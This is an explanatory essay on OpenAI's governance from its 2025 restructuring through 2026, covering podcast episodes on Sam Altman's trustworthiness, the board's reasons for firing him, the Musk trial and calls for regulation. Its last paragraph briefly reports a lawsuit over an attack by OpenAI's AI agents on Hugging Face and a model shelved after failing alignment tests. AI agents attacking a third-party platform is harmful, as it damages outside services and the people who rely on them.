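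Under the plan of December 2024, OpenAI's business would become such a corporation. The charity would give up control of it in return for shares, at a value set by independent advisers. The charity would then hire its own staff and spend the proceeds on causes such as health, education and science. OpenAI said the plan would make the charity one of the best-funded in history.

Critics replied that money was a poor substitute for control. In Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether it was better for philanthropy "to take their share of that money and go" or to follow the purpose. She thought OpenAI's purpose was "very clear". The charity existed to make sure that AGI went well, which even a large hospital grant does not do. In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI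 employees made a similar case in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware mattered more than any other critic because either could have gone to court to block the conversion. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI was headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. Musk was already suing OpenAI over its departure from its founding purpose.

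On 5 May 2025 Altman and Taylor announced that the charity would keep control after all. They said they had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation and remove its profit caps.

The announcement left open what "control" would mean in practice. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, recorded the next day, Chan Loui discussed the safeguards still missing, including a charity board with its own money and staff and enough access to information to do its job. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of community organisations, kept pressing the company to stick to its mission and manage its charitable assets properly. Two of the coalition's leaders, Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar, explained these efforts in *The quest to keep OpenAI honest* (2025), released that September.

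### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
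|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The charity's board | The company's own board, with the charity as a shareholder | The charity, which appoints the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| What the charity receives | Everything above the caps | Shares, in an amount still to be set | About 26 percent, with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |

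The charity exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for a 26 percent stake in the company. The stake is valuable at once, whereas the old claim might have yielded nothing if OpenAI were only very successful. The charity promptly committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society against risks from AI. But if OpenAI builds AGI and earns unprecedented sums, most of the gain will now go to private shareholders. The founders had designed the caps for exactly that case. Mowshowitz called the deal potentially the largest theft in human history, because he thought the charity's old claim was worth far more than what it got. How far he is right depends on how likely such profits are, and OpenAI had spent years telling investors and the public that they were a real possibility.

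The attorneys general also obtained conditions on how the company is run:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand changes to the company's safety measures and can halt the release of a model.
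- Kolter, the committee's chairman, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and it undertook to stay in California.

The second condition is stricter than what the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may balance the public purpose against profit. It also gives the attorneys general a definite requirement to enforce, which outsiders did not have in 2023. A separate agreement with Microsoft now requires a panel of independent experts to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, which addresses part of Hao's complaint about vagueness.

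The overlap between the two boards weakens these powers. When the deal closed, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter was also a director of the company, including Altman. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but its board would mostly be dismissing its own members. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second foundation director would not sit on the company's board, which still leaves a large overlap. The foundation's wealth is also almost entirely in OpenAI shares, so stopping an important product would shrink its endowment. And none of the conditions prevents a repeat of November 2023, when the staff's threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to hire them defeated the board.

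Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had helped organise *Not For Private Gain*, discussed the safety committee in *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, an interview recorded a week after the deal. The committee had four members, all part-time volunteers, and no permanent staff. It would have to rely largely on the company for information about what OpenAI's models could do, much as the old board did when it stopped believing Altman. Whitmer wanted OpenAI to hire people to run the committee, appoint more independent directors who understood AI safety, and publish more about how it was keeping to its mission. He thought the arrangement could still work if the directors used their powers, and said he would hope for the best but also "prepare for the worst".

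## 2026: Altman's trustworthiness and the Musk trial

TBD released three episodes about OpenAI within three weeks in the spring of 2026. By then the company had its new corporate structure and was preparing to go public. The episodes focused mainly on whether people could trust Altman, whereas the show had focused in December 2023 on whether a charity's board could hold a company like OpenAI to its mission.

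### "Why OpenAI Bought a Talk Show"

The 10 April episode was about OpenAI's purchase eight days earlier of TBPN, a live online talk show on technology and business. The guest was Mike Isaac, the New York Times reporter who had appeared in the week of Altman's firing. TBPN's hosts, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, stream for more than three hours a day. TheWrap's *The Media Front* describes their opinions as "boosterish" and their audience as small but influential, and repeats a Financial Times estimate that the deal was worth "low hundreds of millions".

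According to the episode, the purchase came in the run-up to the share sale, when OpenAI had good reason to care what investors heard about it. Andrew Marantz, a New Yorker writer, said that month in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the company's latest funding round had reached about $122 billion, the largest in history. As far as he could tell, the company was still losing money.

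Altman wrote that he didn't expect TBPN's hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). The contract terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, let TBPN pick its own guests and topics and bar OpenAI from directing its editorial calendar. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reported that TBPN now answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who looks after the political interests that the show covers. The people protected by the promise of independence also depend on OpenAI for money, a weakness the promise shares with the rules OpenAI wrote for itself in 2019.

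What OpenAI expected to gain is less clear. Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that if a fairly independent show already airs views a company likes, buying it only hurts the show's credibility.

### "Who is Sam Altman Anyway?"

On Sunday 12 April the guest was Marantz, who had just published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker with Ronan Farrow. The episode opens with Loopt, Altman's earlier company, where staff asked the board to replace him. This makes November 2023 look like the second time people who worked closely with Altman had gone over his head. Start-up employees often fall out with founders, so Loopt proves little by itself. The investigation is stronger evidence because so many people at OpenAI came to the same view of him.

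Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. They also drew on Sutskever's memos to the board and the notes of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In early October 2023, Sutskever had told some fellow directors of about 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled OpenAI's executives. He sent the memos, which included some seventy pages of Slack messages, as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

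Neither set contains a single decisive piece of evidence. The allegations include that Altman offered the same job to two people and gave contradictory accounts of who would appear on a live stream. "It wasn't one thing", Marantz said in *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, an episode of the podcast Offline. The board defended its decision badly, partly because a long series of small incidents is hard to put into a public statement and each one sounds petty on its own.

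Some of the incidents were more serious because they affected the board's ability to supervise Altman. Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard of it only when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Farrow said people also accused Altman of deceiving directors and executives about which safety tests a product needed. Toner had made a similar charge in 2024 without giving details. The India case was an omission, but the board needed to know about skipped safety reviews to keep the company to its mission.

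When Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three confirmed that the pact existed, though Altman disputed how the reporters described it and Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic". The board was alarmed to learn of it later. It was supposed to decide whether Altman kept his job, and he had offered two colleagues the same power without telling the directors.

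OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but in the investigation, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 percent. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which the company disputes. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied to the article that the company's present alignment team is one of its largest research programmes and among the richest in computing power. The size of the present team doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promise to the earlier one. Mowshowitz accepts that the present team does useful work, but doubts that the work would be enough to control AI much more capable than people.

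Marantz gave a more recent example of the behaviour people had complained about. In February 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US government because it would not let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Marantz said Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI insisted on the same limits, but anyone who heard only the public statement would not have known that Altman was negotiating.

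### Altman's replies

Altman disputes some of these accounts and says he doesn't remember others. Amodei's notes describe a confrontation over a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Amodei said that Altman denied the clause existed and that he had to read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember this. On a call just after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and people heard him answer, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying this but doesn't deny it.

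Altman's account of himself is milder. He told Farrow that he had long been a people pleaser, that this had caused problems and that he had changed over time. Offline also quotes him as promising to be "less conflict averse". He says his statements about the dangers of AI shifted so much because he adapted to changing circumstances, which Farrow thought was partly fair. Farrow thinks Altman works out what the other person wants and then says he wants it too, but does not regard him as a schemer. The difference matters little to a board, because its directors end up misinformed either way.

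Both Sutskever's and Amodei's documents date from their time at OpenAI, before they had founded rival companies to promote. The reporters also shared findings in Altman's favour. Farrow said that rivals, including intermediaries of Elon Musk, had spread damaging rumours about Altman's private life, and that months of work on the most persistent one had found no evidence for it.

The investigation contradicts Altman's statement that he was going to accept his dismissal until other people fought back. It describes a "war room" in his San Francisco house from the day of the firing, and Altman said that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

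### The WilmerHale review and the board's reasons

In its March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI did not say what had caused the "loss of trust" between Altman and the board, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted. Farrow and Marantz found that WilmerHale had briefed directors orally and that the review produced no written report. Six insiders said this was meant to keep the allegations about Altman's integrity from coming out, according to *Investigative Report Labels OpenAI's Sam Altman a Sociopath*, an article on the New Yorker's findings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the reporters that the doubts might make another investigation necessary.

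Mowshowitz concludes that the review was "mostly fake", because Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, limited it to narrow claims about possible crimes. That goes too far, since WilmerHale partly vindicated the old directors. The missing report is a bigger problem for the firm's other main finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", because nobody outside can check which allegations the lawyers examined or how they judged them. That finding was weak anyway, since a board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

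The summary also said that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, but Sutskever wrote in his memos that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". The summary may be narrowly accurate, since Sutskever wasn't objecting to a particular product. But he saw honesty as a safety issue because he thought a company that might build AGI needed a leader whose word people could rely on.

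The board's detailed reasons for firing Altman, which O'Leary asked Hao about in December 2023, are now mostly known. Toner supplied some of them, and two reporters got much of the rest from documents and insiders. However, the full memos remain unpublished, and no neutral account establishes which of the incidents happened as Sutskever described them, so the public knows more about what the directors believed than about whether they were right.

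### "Musk v. Altman"

The third episode, *Musk v. Altman*, came out on 1 May, in the first week of the trial. The guest was Gerrit De Vynck, a technology reporter at the Washington Post. Slate's description says the case has "massive implications" for the AI industry, but the question might come down to "who do people dislike more?"

Musk had helped found and fund OpenAI. He claimed he had supported a charity that Altman and Brockman then turned into a business. The Journal, a Wall Street Journal podcast, reported that on the stand he called himself "a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup". In an earlier television interview, he had compared OpenAI to a group that raises money to save the Amazon rainforest, then becomes a lumber company and cuts the trees down. On the New York Times podcast The Daily, Isaac described Musk's warning that no charity would be safe if the court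 let OpenAI get away with what it had done.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that only Musk claimed to have heard the promises he was relying on. Brockman testified that the mission had always been his main motivation. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker said on The Tech Report that Musk's side needed a document committing OpenAI never to pursue profit, but had been unable to produce one.

The New Yorker investigation contains some support for each side. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to work there. Musk was therefore probably not the only person to hear a similar assurance. But what Altman told recruits does not establish what he promised Musk as a donor, or that any such promise was legally binding. And Mowshowitz, though one of Altman's harsher critics, found the article's history of Altman's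 break with Musk consistent with Altman's account and inconsistent with Musk's.

Because so little was in writing, much depended on whom the jurors believed. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk so aggressively that Musk asked whether he could answer without interruption. "I don't know", Savitt replied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ringside at Musk’s Combative Week in Court*. Musk's lawyer, Stephen Molo, began his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was trustworthy, in effect raising the old board's complaint. Altman said under oath that he thought so, or would like to believe so.

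Slate's question about dislike was therefore a reasonable guess at what might sway a jury, but it blurs the difference between disliking a witness and disbelieving him. The jurors also had to decide whether Musk had a valid legal claim, which is a narrower question than which billionaire had behaved worse.

KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* recounts that the federal court in Oakland ruled against Musk in May after a three-week trial. The ruling doesn't show that Altman was honest with his directors in 2023. They had complained that he withheld information from them or misled them, while Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded.

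The verdict came at a good time for OpenAI's plans to sell shares. PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026), broadcast on 21 May, mentioned reports that the company would go public very soon. Anthropic had gone public by November, according to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. No report of OpenAI completing a listing has turned up.

Nor has any later TBD episode about OpenAI. The show still covered AI that spring, with episodes on the split over it among Donald Trump's supporters and on whether anybody likes it.

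### Altman's character and the case for regulation

The show has good reason to examine Altman's character. The old board said it fired him for a lack of candour, so nobody can explain the crisis without asking whether he was candid. The question still matters because the foundation's safety committee relies largely on OpenAI for information about its models, so safety oversight depends partly on the honesty of the company's managers.

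Until recently, when interviewers asked whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, Altman clearly said yes. When Farrow and Marantz asked, he said instead that many businesses could have a huge effect on society. He later sent them a statement saying that the job did demand "a heightened level of integrity".

Aronoff's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* (2026), in the New Republic, objected to how much Altman dominates the conversation about AI. Altman had just told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The magazine also ran her article as *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, with a subheading that objects more sharply that it suits technology executives if people discuss their opinions and morals instead of how to regulate their companies. In April, Jacobin's *The Hollow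 Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) had argued, in reply to the New Yorker, that the industry would demand the same speed and scale whoever led it.

Hao had made a related point on TBD in 2023, when she said it would worry her to see any three people hold so much power over AI. A show about whether Altman is a good man can leave listeners thinking that a better man would solve the problem. Marantz and Farrow were aware of this. The description of *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem*, an episode of Channels with Peter Kafka, includes both the question of whether to trust Altman with so much power and the question of whether to trust anyone with it.

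Aronoff is right about where a solution has to come from, but reporting on Altman's character can support her case. The directors did not know about the release in India because Altman didn't tell them. If the law had required OpenAI to report a skipped safety review to a regulator, and punished it for failing to, much less would have depended on his candour. The investigation also describes Altman calling for rules in public while OpenAI quietly lobbied against bills that contained much of what he had asked for. Reporters could not have exposed that without comparing what he said to different audiences. A profile becomes a distraction when it covers only his character and leaves out why so much depended on him.

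In 2023, O'Leary had dismissed self-regulation in AI as naive. But in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). That was real restraint, although OpenAI set the standards itself and could change them. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November over a July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.
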